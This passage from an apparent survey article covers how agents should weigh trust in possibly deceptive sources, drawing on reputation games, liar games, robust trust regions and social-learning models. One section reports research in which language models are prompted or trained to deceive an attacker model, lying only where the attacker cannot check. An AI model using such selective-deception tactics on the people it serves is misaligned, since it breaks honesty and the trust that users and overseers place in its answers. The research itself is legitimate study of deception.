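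### Keeping each lie small

A source can also keep its credibility by making each lie resemble the truth. Enßlin and colleagues simulated this in a game where agents talk in pairs about how honest the agents in the game are. Each agent tries to seem as honest as possible. When agents lie, they have a 10% chance of "blushing", which gives the lie away.

A critical listener judges a message partly by how surprising it is, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief expressed in the message and the listener's own belief. The listener compares this with the median surprise of the last ten messages. A liar therefore starts from its estimate of the listener's belief and shifts that estimate in the direction it wants. It draws the size of the lie at random from the range of surprise that listeners expect of honest messages, then multiplies it by a caution factor of 0.3. At the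 scale used at the start of the game, the average lie is about 0.4 bits.

A speaker with a good reputation can tell larger lies. If a listener considers only the speaker's reputation and how surprising a message is, it will accept a message nine times as surprising from a speaker with a 90% reputation as from one with a 10% reputation before deciding that the message is more likely to be a lie than the truth.

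The researchers ran 100 simulations of each setup, with three agents and different strategies for the least honest one. When this agent lied often but not always, its average reputation was about 0.2, because it kept lowering its own reputation by admitting how dishonest it was. When it lied every time, its average reputation was about 0.4. Flattering listeners and seeking out those with poor reputations worked even better. The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time but had an average reputation of only about 0.65, because it often contradicted what the others believed.

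A source can do well in this game without ever making an honest statement. But its lies must still contain much of what the listener already believes, and the listener may have learned some of that from honest speakers.

Large lies can also work if the liar repeats them enough. In another simulation, one agent kept insisting that it was extremely honest. Critical listeners who started out skeptical at first grew more skeptical. After five rounds, the constant exaggeration had so raised the level of surprise they considered normal that they began to believe the claims. The most skeptical listener was the most vulnerable, because the claims had surprised it most. The effect wore off as the claims stopped being new. Enßlin and colleagues describe many of the game's rules as ad hoc choices, so the results illustrate how such tactics could work rather than how well they work on people.

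### Misleading an attacker that tracks its trust

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can mislead an agent that is watching for lies. The manipulative source is a model with a defensible purpose, which is to protect private information by persuading an attacker that the attack has succeeded when the attacker has learned something false.

In one scenario, the attacker wants to find out where an employee named Diana works. Both sides know the company's structure, and the defender knows that Diana is on the Escalation team, in the Support department of the Operations division. The defender doesn't know whether the attacker already knows the division. If the defender says that Diana works in another division, an attacker that knows the division will catch the lie. A successful defender admits what the attacker already knows and lies about the rest,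 for example by saying that Diana works in Logistics, another department of Operations.

The attacker was Gemini 3 Flash, instructed to keep a trust score that starts at 5. Contradictions and evasive replies lower the score. Correct replies to test questions, which the attacker already knows the answers to, can raise it. If the score reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender loses. The defender wins if the attacker ends the conversation confident in a false answer and has learned no new part of the true one.

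The researchers built 300 scenarios, used 225 of them for training, and held two conversations on each of the other 75. The attacker had some prior knowledge in about two thirds of the test scenarios. The table shows how often each defender fooled the attacker.

| Defender | Attacker has prior knowledge | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to give wrong answers | 4.2% | 37.3% |
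| Qwen3-14B, told to consider the attacker's beliefs | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, same instructions | 26.7% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same instructions | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the task | 42.4% | 51.3% |

Simply giving wrong answers worked fairly often overall but almost never when the attacker could check some of them. The trained model in the last row had earned rewards both for fooling the attacker and for correctly estimating what it knew. Rewarding only the estimate raised the success rate against informed attackers from 13.2% to 40.6%. The same kind of reward raised the rate for another small model, Ministral-3-14B, from 11.5% to 62.5%.

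Most of the defenders' difficulty was in working out which lies the attacker could detect. Telling the untrained Qwen defender exactly what the attacker knew raised its success rate against informed attackers from 16.7% to 59.4%. The same information raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate across all scenarios from 58.7% to 99.3%.

The attacker could protect itself by hiding what it knew. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate as the defender against informed attackers fell from 34.4% to 20.8% when the attackers were instructed to bluff about their knowledge. Using a stronger model as the attacker didn't help. With the same instructions, the untrained Qwen defender fooled GPT-5.4 in 50.7% of all scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash in 36.0%.

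These rates show a source telling the truth selectively, where it expects the agent can check. However, they depend on a trust score that the researchers wrote into the attacker's instructions, and on conversations that typically lasted only three to five exchanges. They also don't measure how easily a source could mislead an ordinary agent that isn't looking for lies.

### When a source can do without the truth

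A defender has no need to tell the truth when the attacker can't check its replies. In an early version of *Playing Along*, the attacker had no list of the possible answers, so the defender could invent departments that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fooled the attacker every time.

A source can also get away with more lies when the agent checks its answers late. In the example of the 18 true answers, the agent checked each answer before asking the next question. Suppose instead that the source can answer ten questions before the agent discovers the first lie. A source that the agent trusts at 95% can then lie ten times, and the agent loses 3.3 bits each time. The total loss of 33 bits is far more than the 13.8 bits the agent gained while the source was building its reputation.

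Penalties can make up for infrequent checks, but only if the source has to keep answering. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies households that have solar panels and report their own electricity use. The meter shows only what a household uses minus what its panels produce, and the household pays according to its report, so it wants to report as little as the meter allows. Wu and colleagues propose a penalty proportional to the change from one report to the next. A household that reports too little risks a penalty later, if the meter shows its true use and it has to raise its report.

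In their simplest case, the meter shows either the household's true use, which never changes, or zero. The table gives the smallest penalty, calculated from their formula, that makes honesty the household's best choice throughout. At a penalty rate of 3, the household pays three times the change in its report.

| Chance that the meter shows the true use | One report | Two reports | Ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
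| 50% | No penalty works | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | No penalty works | 19.0 | 10.6 |

With somewhat smaller penalties, the household's best strategy is what Wu and colleagues call "lying-till-busted", in which it reports zero until the meter reveals its true use and is honest from then on. When the household makes more reports, smaller penalties are enough to keep it honest, because it has more future chances of being exposed. A household that reports only once is never penalized, since there is no later report to compare with the first.

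A source that needs the agent to believe it only once is in the same position. A fraudulent online shop can take the agent's money and reopen under another name. It has no record to protect, and it may be impossible to fine. The agent has to base its trust on how honest unfamiliar websites usually are. If 95% of them tell the truth and the agent trusts them accordingly, it can lose 3.3 bits from a new website's first reply. A dishonest website benefits from the trust that honest ones have earned. If such frauds became common, agents would have reason to trust all unfamiliar websites less.

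## How much should an agent trust a source, and what do errors in trust cost?

On average, an agent does best when its trust in a source equals the share of the source's replies that are true. Small errors in either direction do little harm. Large errors can do more harm when the agent trusts too much, because there is no limit to what it can lose, whereas an agent that trusts too little only misses what the source could have taught it.

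### The cost curve

Suppose a source is right 70% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers. For an agent with trust t, the information gain minus the disturbance comes to:

net change = 1 + 0.7 log₂ t + 0.3 log₂ (1 − t)

| Agent's trust | Average change in accuracy (bits per reply) | Shortfall from the best possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 60% | +0.09 | 0.03 |
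| 70% | +0.12 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.08 | 0.04 |
| 86% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| 95% | −0.35 | 0.47 |
| 99% | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 99.9% | −1.99 | 2.11 |

Listening helps as long as trust is between 50% and about 86%. The benefit changes little near its peak, so an agent whose trust is ten points from the best level still gets most of it. Above 86%, the agent would do better not to ask. From 99% on, each further nine in the agent's trust (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) increases the average loss by about one bit per reply, because 30% of the replies are false and the loss from each false reply grows by 3.3 bits, so the loss has no upper limit as trust approaches 100%.

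Overconfidence is most dangerous with mediocre sources, because a more accurate source leaves more room for error in how much the agent trusts it. If the source is right 60% of the time, listening becomes harmful once trust exceeds 69%. The limit rises to 96% for a source that is right 80% of the time and 99.9% for one that is right 90% of the time.

An agent that isn't sure how accurate a source is should set its trust to the average of the possible accuracies, weighted by how likely each is. If a website is equally likely to be right 95% or 45% of the time, the agent should trust its next reply at 70%. The average works because the net change rises linearly with the source's accuracy.

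### The cost of too little trust

A source that is right 95% of the time offers 0.71 bits per reply. An agent with 70% trust in it gains 0.42 bits, and an agent with 50% trust gains nothing. Neither ends up less accurate than it started. But an agent that distrusts the source enough to take its replies as evidence for the opposite suffers losses as large as those from blind trust. With 5% trust in this source, an agent loses 3.1 bits per reply.

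*Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (Brown and Nadendla, 2020) shows that partial trust can also give a source a reason to exaggerate. In its model, the receiver averages its own belief with the sender's report, weighting the report by how much it trusts the sender. Suppose a robot guiding a miner out of a mine thinks a tunnel is 60% likely to be clear, while the miner thinks 40% and gives the robot's report half the weight. The robot has to report 80% to bring the miner to 60%, even though both want the miner to get out. In this model, the sender has no reason to deceive a receiver who trusts it completely, since an honest report is enough, or one who doesn't trust it at all, since no report would make a difference.

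### How a surprising reply lowers trust

An agent can learn something about a source from the reply itself. Jawwad Noor and Yuzhao Yang model this in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, where the agent divides its weight between the reply rule the source claims to follow and an alternative. With a starting weight of w on the stated rule, it interprets the reply by a mixture of the two:

assumed reply rule = w × stated rule + (1 − w) × alternative rule

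After the reply, Bayes' rule changes the weight as well as the agent's belief about the world:

new weight = w × P(reply | stated rule) / [w × P(reply | stated rule) + (1 − w) × P(reply | alternative rule)]

These probabilities are averages over the possible states, weighted by the agent's prior. The agent therefore gives the stated rule more weight only if it considered the reply more likely under that rule than under the alternative.

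In one of their examples, someone gets a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. A scammer would send this message whether or not the sibling needed help. Suppose the recipient gives a scam a 1% chance and thinks the sibling is equally likely to need money or not. If the sibling texts often, and would send such a message 90% of the time when in need and 10% of the time otherwise, the message makes the recipient 89% sure that the sibling needs money. Now suppose the sibling rarely texts, and those figures are 0.9% and 0.1%. The sibling is still nine times as likely to send the message when in need, so a recipient who ruled out a scam would be 90% sure in both cases. But a recipient who allows for a scam now gives it a 67% chance, and is only 63% sure that the sibling needs money.

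Noor and Yang also prove a converse. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, making a reply rarer by the same proportion in every state doesn't change what the agent concludes from it. If an agent lacks this property but keeps the other standard ones, then under some technical conditions it must behave as if it were mixing the stated rule with a single alternative. One of the properties it keeps protects it from a bookmaker who could otherwise sell it a bet and then charge it to swap back. This protection requires the agent to use the same starting weight and the same alternative for every rule the source might claim to follow. The model therefore leaves out a common reason for suspicion, that the claim sounds too good. Noor and Yang accept that it applies only to a range of claims that the agent finds equally credible.

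### Confirmation bias without bad reasoning

The weight depends on how surprising the reply was, so a source gains trust by agreeing with the agent and loses trust by disagreeing. In Noor and Yang's example, a student who is 90% sure that their research is strong gets feedback from an adviser. The adviser's feedback matches the quality of the research 90% of the time, and the adviser tells the student this. The student gives this claim a weight of 50% and otherwise assumes that the feedback is random.

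If the feedback is favorable, the student raises the weight on the adviser's claim to 62%. If it is unfavorable, the student lowers the weight to 26%, because bad news is more likely when feedback is random. A student who fully trusted the adviser would drop from 90% to 50% confidence after unfavorable feedback, but this student drops only to 79%. If 90% of such students really do strong research, their average confidence should stay at 90% after feedback, but it rises to nearly 93%.

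Noor and Yang assume that an agent's doubts never make it update in the wrong direction. They prove that confident agents then drift toward what they already believe whenever the source's claim is true and the source is more accurate in both states than the alternative they have in mind. If the source is less accurate than the alternative in both states, the drift goes the other way. The starting weight affects only the size of the drift.

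The same mechanism can make an agent distrust an honest source. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of the wrong answer and asks a source that is right 90% of the time. The agent is 80% confident that the source is that accurate. It gives the remaining 20% to the possibility that the source answers at random (middle columns) or gives the wrong answer 90% of the time (last two columns). The table shows what happens if the source keeps giving the right answer, with each reply based on separate evidence.

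| True replies so far | Weight on "accurate" (or random) | Belief in the truth | Weight on "accurate" (or liar) | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 1 | 53% | 19% | 39% | 13% |
| 2 | 44% | 39% | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | 54% | 55% | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | 79% | 80% | 17% | 17% |

An agent that suspects random answers trusts the source less for two replies and then regains its trust, because random answers wouldn't keep agreeing with one another. If it stopped listening after the second reply, it would still be 61% sure of the wrong answer. An agent that suspects a liar never recovers, because a consistent liar would give exactly these replies if the agent's original belief were right. Further replies therefore can't settle the matter. This is the trap in Cheng and Hsiaw's mirroring equilibrium, and here the agent falls into it even though the source is honest.

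Limited trust explains only some kinds of confirmation bias. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with opposing views on capital punishment the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and people on both sides became more convinced. In Noor and Yang's model, two conflicting replies push everyone in the same direction if everyone suspects the source of the same thing, so both sides can become more certain of their views only if they suspect it of different things.

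### What happens when a learner trusts an expert completely

An agent that never doubts its source avoids these problems but has no protection against a bad source. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study a learner that assumes an expert always picks the best option. If the expert misleads it often enough, the learner becomes confident in a false hypothesis.

A small example shows where the threshold comes from. A learner has to choose between two slot machines. Machine B pays out 40% of the time. Machine A pays out 80% of the time, but the learner thinks 80% and 20% are equally likely. An expert shows the learner a series of wins and losses without revealing which machine produced them. The learner assumes the expert played the better machine, so it expects wins 80% of the time if A is good and 40% if A is bad.

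If the expert plays A every time, about 21 plays typically give the learner odds of a thousand to one in favor of the truth. If the expert secretly plays B 40% of the time, reaching those odds takes about 140 plays. At 47%, the share of wins falls to 61%, which is equally far from both predictions, and the learner can't decide. If the expert plays B half the time, about 290 plays give the same odds in favor of the false hypothesis. The learner then plays B and wins 40% of the time, as it expected, so nothing it sees corrects the mistake.

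### Inferring how the expert behaves

The remedy that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose is to learn about the expert and the world together. The learner no longer assumes that the expert always picks the best option. It starts with a range of possible policies, where a policy is how often the expert picks each option. For each combination of a policy and a hypothesis about the world, it calculates how likely the observed payoffs would be:

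P(payoff | world, policy) = Σ P(expert picks option | policy) × P(payoff | option, world)

An exact calculation is usually impractical, so the learner keeps a large sample of combinations and gives more weight to those that predict the payoffs well. At each step, it estimates whether it would learn more about which option is best from the expert's next payoff or its own, and learns from that one.

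This solves the problem with the slot machines. If the expert plays each machine half the time, the learner sees wins 60% of the time. An expert choosing between machines that pay out 20% and 40% of the time could never win that often, so A must be the good machine. If the expert always plays B, the learner sees wins 40% of the time, which fits both hypotheses, so the learner gets no useful information but isn't misled.

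The argument assumes that the expert can't fabricate payoffs. An expert who could invent them would show wins 30% of the time. That rate is impossible if A is good, since even the worse machine pays out 40% of the time, so the learner would conclude that A is bad. The method also assumes that the expert's policy never changes, which excludes a source that builds trust before exploiting it. Most sources of text are less restricted than this expert, because a website can publish anything.

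In the main test, the researchers simulated 500 possible worlds with 20 options each. The expert picked the best option half the time and a random option otherwise. In worlds where the expert's payoffs could have identified the best option, a learner that assumed the expert was always right kept making poor choices. The learner that modeled the expert detected the problem and switched to its own experience, which protected it but gave up whatever it could have learned from the expert's good choices. That loss can be large. With a fully reliable expert in worlds of the same type, a learner that chose between the expert's payoffs and its own had lost 99% less after 500 steps than one that learned alone.

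Another simulation used an expert that tried to steer learners toward the worst hypothesis. When the expert was rarely honest, learners that trusted it completely did worse than if they had known nothing. When the expert mixed in enough honest payoffs, these learners still found the best option. The learner that models the expert was not tested against this deceptive expert, so modeling the expert has been shown to work only against incompetence.

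### When calibrated trust still misleads

A simpler way to set trust is to count how often the source has been right. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) simulates this with a coin game. A magician has eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads range from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The magician picks one and flips it 500 times, predicting the result before each flip. The player has to work out which coin it is.

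The player updates twice per flip, once on the prediction and once on the result. Its trust in the magician follows the same formula as in Enßlin and colleagues' reputation game: correct predictions plus one, divided by all predictions plus two. The player interprets a prediction of heads by this rule:

P(predicts heads | coin) = t × P(heads | coin) + (1 − t) × P(tails | coin)

With 50% trust, the player ignores the prediction. With less, it takes a prediction of heads as evidence for tails.

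The researchers varied how the magician lies and how often, and ran each combination 1,000 times. In "simple lying", the magician always predicts the less likely side. In "gambler's lying", the magician flips the coin in secret first and predicts the opposite of what came up. In "clairvoyant lying", the magician knows the result in advance and predicts the opposite.

The player did worst with coins that land heads 70% or 80% of the time, when the magician's lies sometimes come true. With the 80% coin, a player facing a simple liar gradually becomes convinced that it is the 90% coin. The most and least blatant lies did less damage. If the coin always lands heads and the magician always predicts tails, the player soon learns to reverse the predictions, and if the coin is fair, the predictions are right half the time and the player learns to ignore them.

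The player's trust is perfectly calibrated, but the player is misled because it assumes the wrong reply rule. The magician always predicts tails and is right 20% of the time, and the player's trust settles at 20%. But the player treats each prediction as new evidence about the coin, even though the magician would make the same prediction every time and repeating it adds nothing. With 20% trust, the player calculates that a prediction of tails is 74% likely if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and 68% likely if it lands heads 80% of the time. Each prediction therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the 90% coin, which is the wrong one, by about 1.09. The results of the flips favor the right coin by a factor of only about 1.05 per flip on average, so the predictions outweigh them.

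Trpin and colleagues found that an honest magician who always predicts the more likely side does almost as much damage as the liar, because the honest predictions are just as repetitive and the player overcounts them in the same way.

Players who ignored the magician were usually the most accurate overall. Within 500 flips, they always became 95% sure of the right coin. Players who listened to a simple liar failed to do so in 44% of cases across all the magician's levels of honesty. When they succeeded, they needed about 170 flips on average, compared with 275 for players who ignored the magician. This comparison somewhat overstates the listeners' speed, since the averages exclude the cases where they failed. Trpin and colleagues conclude that the better strategy depends on whether the agent values speed or accuracy.

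When the magician lied only about 60% of the time, trust settled near 50% and the predictions did little harm. The pattern also held for players who trusted the magician for the first 10, 25 or 50 flips. But the player always saw the result right after each prediction. The researchers acknowledge that a liar who first earned the player's trust, and then lied about things the player couldn't check, would do more damage.

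### Limiting how far any reply can move the agent

An agent can also prepare for deception without trying to detect it. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an agent whose adviser, for example an AI system, may be working against it. The adviser has some information and reports how probable it considers each state. With a known probability, which the paper calls alignment, the report is truthful. Otherwise the adviser can report anything, and the agent assumes it will choose whatever does the most harm. The agent looks for the way to use reports that gives the best average result in this worst case.

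The agent's best strategy always amounts to using a trust region, a set of reports that it takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the agent acts as if it had received the nearest report inside it, where distance depends on how much the agent would lose by acting on a wrong belief. When there are only two states, the region is a range of probabilities around the prior. If the range is 33% to 67%, for instance, the agent treats a report of 95% as 67%.

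The agent limits extreme reports because they give an adversary the most influence. A dishonest adviser can claim to be certain every time, even though honest advisers are rarely close to certain.

### A worked case with two states

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no. The adviser's true belief in "yes" is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. The agent states its own probability of "yes", and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). An agent that ignores the adviser always says 50% and has an average error of 0.25. If the adviser were certain to be honest, the agent could repeat the adviser's reports and reduce its average error to 0.167.

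The table shows the solution to Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case and the average error if the adviser does as much harm as it can whenever it isn't aligned.

| Alignment | Reports taken at face value | Error using this range | Error taking every report at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 80% | 33% to 67% | 0.225 | 0.283 |
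| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.172 | 0.173 |

With 80% alignment, an agent that takes every report at face value does worse than one that ignores the adviser. Limiting the reports to the range from 33% to 67% makes the adviser useful again.

After a high report, the agent should believe "yes" with a probability of at most 67%, because it can't tell honest high reports from misleading ones. Out of 1,000 consultations, an honest adviser reports more than 67% about 261 times, and its average belief in "yes" those times is 84%. An adversary replies in 200 consultations. In half of these, it thinks the answer is probably no, with an average belief in "yes" of 25%, and sends a high report to mislead the agent. Across all 361 high reports, the average probability of "yes" is 67%.

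If the adviser turns out to be honest, these protective limits would raise the agent's error from 0.167 to 0.190, which is still far better than ignoring the adviser.

The limits of the trust region needn't be symmetrical. Dworczak and Smolin show that the region shifts toward beliefs at which new information changes the agent's best action little, since an adversary can do less harm there. They also show that the agent can do as well as if it had known the adversary's strategy in advance when there are finitely many possible reports and types of private information.

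In radiology, they suggest, a hospital could set upper and lower limits on an AI system's estimates of cancer risk and replace any estimate outside them with the nearest limit. An estimate close to certainty would then count as strong evidence, but a doctor would need further tests or a second opinion before treating the question as settled.

### How much alignment is enough?

When there are two possible states, an adviser is worth consulting only if its alignment is above 50%. At or below 50%, an adversary can lie just often enough to cancel out the honest reports. For example, if an adviser knows the answer but reports the opposite half the time, each reply is equally likely whichever answer is true.

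The more possible answers there are, the less often an adviser can be honest and still make its replies useless. Suppose a bus leaves from one of four equally likely stops, and the adviser knows which one. To make its replies useless, the adviser must name each wrong stop as often as the right one, so it can be honest at most 25% of the time. In general, Dworczak and Smolin find that the highest rate of honesty at which replies can still be useless lies between one divided by the number of states and one half, depending on what the adviser knows. An adviser that is honest more than half the time is always worth consulting if every bit of information is useful to the agent.

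An adviser just above the threshold may still be nearly useless. If the adviser in the bus example is honest 30% of the time and otherwise names the three wrong stops equally often, its reply gives the agent about 0.01 bits of information. The low threshold also depends on what the adviser knows. In one of their examples, the threshold is one half no matter how many states there are.

The solution changes if the agent has only two actions to choose from and no information of its own. It should then either follow all of the adviser's reports or ignore them all. The alignment it needs depends on how much it stands to gain by switching from one action to the other when that is right, and to lose when that is wrong:

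required alignment = larger of gain and loss / (gain + loss)

The gain and the loss are both averages over the adviser's possible reports. If either is three times the other, the adviser must be aligned more than 75% of the time.

### Should an agent learn trust from the record or limit it?

Basing trust on how many correct answers a source has given works if the source keeps behaving as it did in the past. Limiting trust works without that assumption, but it makes the agent ignore some of an honest source's information. An agent can also do both, by learning how much to trust the source from its past answers and never letting that trust exceed a fixed limit.

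Two versions of the agent from the earlier example illustrate the trade-off. As the source gives 18 true answers in a row, one version's trust rises from 50% to 95%, as before, while the other's stops at 80%.

| What the source does next | Total change, no limit (bits) | Total change, 80% limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +13.8 | +11.2 |
| Lies once | +10.4 | +9.8 |
| Lies ten times before the agent can check | −19.5 | −2.0 |

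The agent loses 2.6 bits by using the limit if the source stays honest, and a single lie isn't enough for the limit to make up that loss. The limit gives a net benefit when the agent discovers lies late, so the choice depends largely on how quickly the agent can check what it hears.

Limiting trust in each reply also offers little protection against a source that repeats itself. If an agent has 80% trust in every reply and treats the replies as independent, four that agree give it odds of 256 to 1 in favor of what they claim. The limit has to apply to everything from one source, including pages that look separate but have the same author. Otherwise, the agent makes the same mistake as the player in the coin game.

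Both methods also need information that the agent may not have. The agent can build a record only from answers it has been able to check. Dworczak and Smolin's limit requires the probability that the adviser is honest, which their model takes as given. The agent could estimate that probability from the record, but a source that plans to exploit the agent can make its record look good. The learner in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' experiments could also try the machines itself and compare the results.

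Limits on trust help least when a decision has only two options. An agent that picks the more likely answer makes the same choice with 80% trust as with 95%, so the limit wouldn't have prevented the $100 mistake in the earlier example.

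## Can an agent protect itself by asking more questions, or better ones?

An agent can protect itself by asking more questions if something limits how often the source can lie, and by asking better ones if it can check some of the answers. But an agent that always chooses the query it expects to learn most from can do worse than one that chooses at random, because it tends to pick the source it overrates.

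### Finding a number when one answer may be a lie

The simplest defence is to ask the same question again. Suppose someone thinks of a number between one and a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the answers are honest, 20 questions are enough, because each answer can halve the possibilities and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If one answer may be a lie, the questioner could ask each question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, which takes at most 41 questions.

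The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked in his autobiography how many questions are necessary. Alfréd Rényi independently had a similar idea, so mathematicians call this the Rényi-Ulam game. Pelc proved in 1987 that the answer is 25, and *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

The questioner keeps two counts: how many numbers fit every answer so far, and how many fit all but one. A number that contradicts two answers is out. With j questions left, the position has a weight:

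weight = (j + 1) × numbers that fit every answer + numbers that fit all but one

The weight counts the ways the rest of the game could go. If the right number is in the first group, the source could lie on any one of the j remaining questions or not at all, which makes j + 1 possibilities. If it is in the second group, the source has already told its one lie and must answer every remaining question truthfully, which leaves one possibility.

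The j remaining answers can form 2ʲ sequences, and each sequence can identify only one number. The questioner therefore can't be sure of finishing if the weight is more than 2ʲ. With 24 questions, the starting weight is 25 million, but there are only 16.8 million sequences. With 25 questions, the weight is 26 million and there are 33.6 million sequences, so this limit doesn't rule out 25 questions.

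The questioner uses that room by writing the numbers in binary and asking about each of the 20 digits. One number then fits all the answers, and the 20 numbers that differ from it in exactly one digit fit all but one answer. With five questions left, the weight is 6 + 20 = 26, below the limit of 32.

The questioner now asks whether the number is in a group containing the leading candidate and 11 of the other 20. A "no" rules out those 11 and leaves ten numbers. It also proves that the source has used its lie, so the remaining answers must be honest, and four are enough to identify the number. A "yes" rules out the other nine, and the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group.

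### What each further lie costs

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, extend the result to any fixed number of lies, k, and to values that aren't equally likely. Leaving out smaller terms, the best strategy takes this many questions on average:

questions ≈ H(X) + k × Σ p(x) log₂ log₂ [1 / p(x)]

The first term is the entropy, which is roughly the number of questions the search would take with an honest source. The second is the number of extra questions needed to work out which answers were lies. Finding a value with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) questions, so each lie could be any one of about that many answers. Identifying one answer among d takes log₂ d bits, which is where the second logarithm comes from.

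Finding one of a million equally likely numbers takes about 19.9 questions if no reply is a lie, and each lie adds about 4.3. Three lies bring the total to roughly 33. Asking each of the 20 questions seven times and taking the majority answer also defeats three lies, but it would take 140 questions.

The saving is possible because later answers tend to expose a lie. Suppose the number is 300,000 and the source falsely says it is above 500,000. The questioner then asks whether it is above 750,000, then 625,000, then 562,500, and the honest answer is "no" every time. Ten such answers in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand searches. When the questioner sees a suspicious run, it repeats only the original question, 2k + 1 times.

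An agent that has to submit all its questions at once can't use earlier answers to choose later questions. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, 2023) studies an agent that sorts items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. Suppose there are 100 items in five groups, the agent doesn't know the number of groups, and up to three answers may be wrong. By the paper's formulas, an agent that chooses each question after seeing the last answer needs at most 1,943 questions. One that fixes its questions in advance needs 34,650, because it has to ask about every pair seven times.

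All of these results assume that the agent knows in advance the maximum number of lies the source can tell. In Ulam's game, each repetition of a lie counts toward that limit, but a website has no such limit and will show the same false page however often the agent looks.

### When the number of lies grows with the number of questions

It is more realistic to limit the share of answers that can be lies, which allows more lies in a longer conversation. Dagan and colleagues summarize what earlier researchers proved about such limits.

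| What limits the false answers | When the agent can still find the truth |
|---|---|
| A share of all answers, with the questions fixed in advance | Up to 1/4 |
| A share of all answers, with each question chosen after the last answer | Below 1/3 |
| A share of the answers so far, at every point in the conversation | Below 1/2 |
| Each answer is wrong at random with a known probability | Any probability except 1/2, though never with certainty |

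A small case shows why a third of the answers being lies is too many. Suppose three candidates remain, the agent will ask 30 questions, and the source may lie ten times. Any useful question separates one candidate from the other two. The source always gives the answer that counts against only one candidate, until one of them has ten answers against it. Say the other two have four and three against them at that point. The agent has asked 17 questions and has 13 left. The source can then give six more answers against the first of these two and seven more against the second, so both end with ten against them and either could be the truth.

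The limit is higher in the third row because the source can't save its lies for the moment when they do the most damage, or tell them all at the start. It must have told enough truths before each lie.

Random errors are easier to overcome than chosen lies because they don't favor any particular false candidate, so the true one gradually gathers the most support. A liar can make all its lies support the same false candidate. With random errors, the number of questions needed is roughly log₂ n / [1 − H(p)], where n is the number of candidates, p is the error rate, and the denominator is the information gained from one reply. If 40% of answers are wrong at random, finding a number up to a million takes about 690 questions. If the source can choose which 40% of its answers are false, no number of questions is enough.

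DePavia and colleagues point out that when errors are random, an agent can never be completely sure of the answer, because every reply could happen to be wrong. The errors also have to be independent, so the agent can't ask one website the same question 690 times.

### Asking several sources

Asking several sources can help where asking one source again doesn't, because different sources may make different mistakes. Suppose an agent asks five websites a yes-or-no question and accepts the majority answer. If each site is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all copy the same page, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

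An adversary can make the majority answer wrong without controlling most of the sites. In the table, the sites it controls are assumed to always give the wrong answer, and the honest ones are assumed to still be right 70% of the time.

| Sites the adversary controls | Majority is right | One site picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 1 of 5 | 65% | 56% |
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 42% |
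| 3 of 5 | 0% | 28% |

If the adversary controls two of the five sites, the majority is right only when all three honest sites are right. The agent would be right more often if it picked one site at random, and more often still if it tossed a coin. Counting sites also gives the adversary a reason to create more of them.

Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, work out how much influence adversaries need when agents learn from one another. In their model, each agent in a network repeatedly observes evidence about which of two hypotheses is true, updates by Bayes' rule, and then averages its belief with its neighbors' beliefs on a logarithmic scale. The adversaries don't know the truth either. They follow the same procedure but interpret their observations by a false rule, and pass on the resulting beliefs.

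Every agent ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis if:

Σ over honest agents (influence × evidence for the truth) < Σ over adversaries (influence × evidence for the falsehood)

Evidence here means how much one observation, as the agent interprets it, shifts the log odds on average. An agent's influence depends on how much weight its neighbors give it, how much weight their neighbors give them, and so on. If the inequality is reversed, every agent eventually becomes certain of the truth.

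In a group of ten agents with equal influence, each agent's observations are right 80% of the time. Each honest agent contributes 1.2 bits of evidence for the truth per observation. An adversary can interpret its observations in reverse and treat them as 99% reliable, which contributes about 4 bits for the falsehood. Two such adversaries can't outweigh the eight honest agents, but three can outweigh the other seven. A single adversary can outweigh the other nine if it treats its reversed observations as more than 99.9996% reliable.

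Ntemos and colleagues prove that a single adversary can always find such a rule, whichever hypothesis is true, if its own observations are informative and it knows how strong the honest agents' combined evidence is. Adversaries with uninformative observations can only push the network toward one fixed answer, which will sometimes be right.

The network in this model has no defenses, and the single adversary wins only because nothing limits how extreme its messages can be. Capping the influence of each reply would remove that advantage. Other researchers have designed agents that discard some of the beliefs they receive, but each agent then needs more neighbors than there are adversaries.

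### Why an agent seeks out the source it overrates

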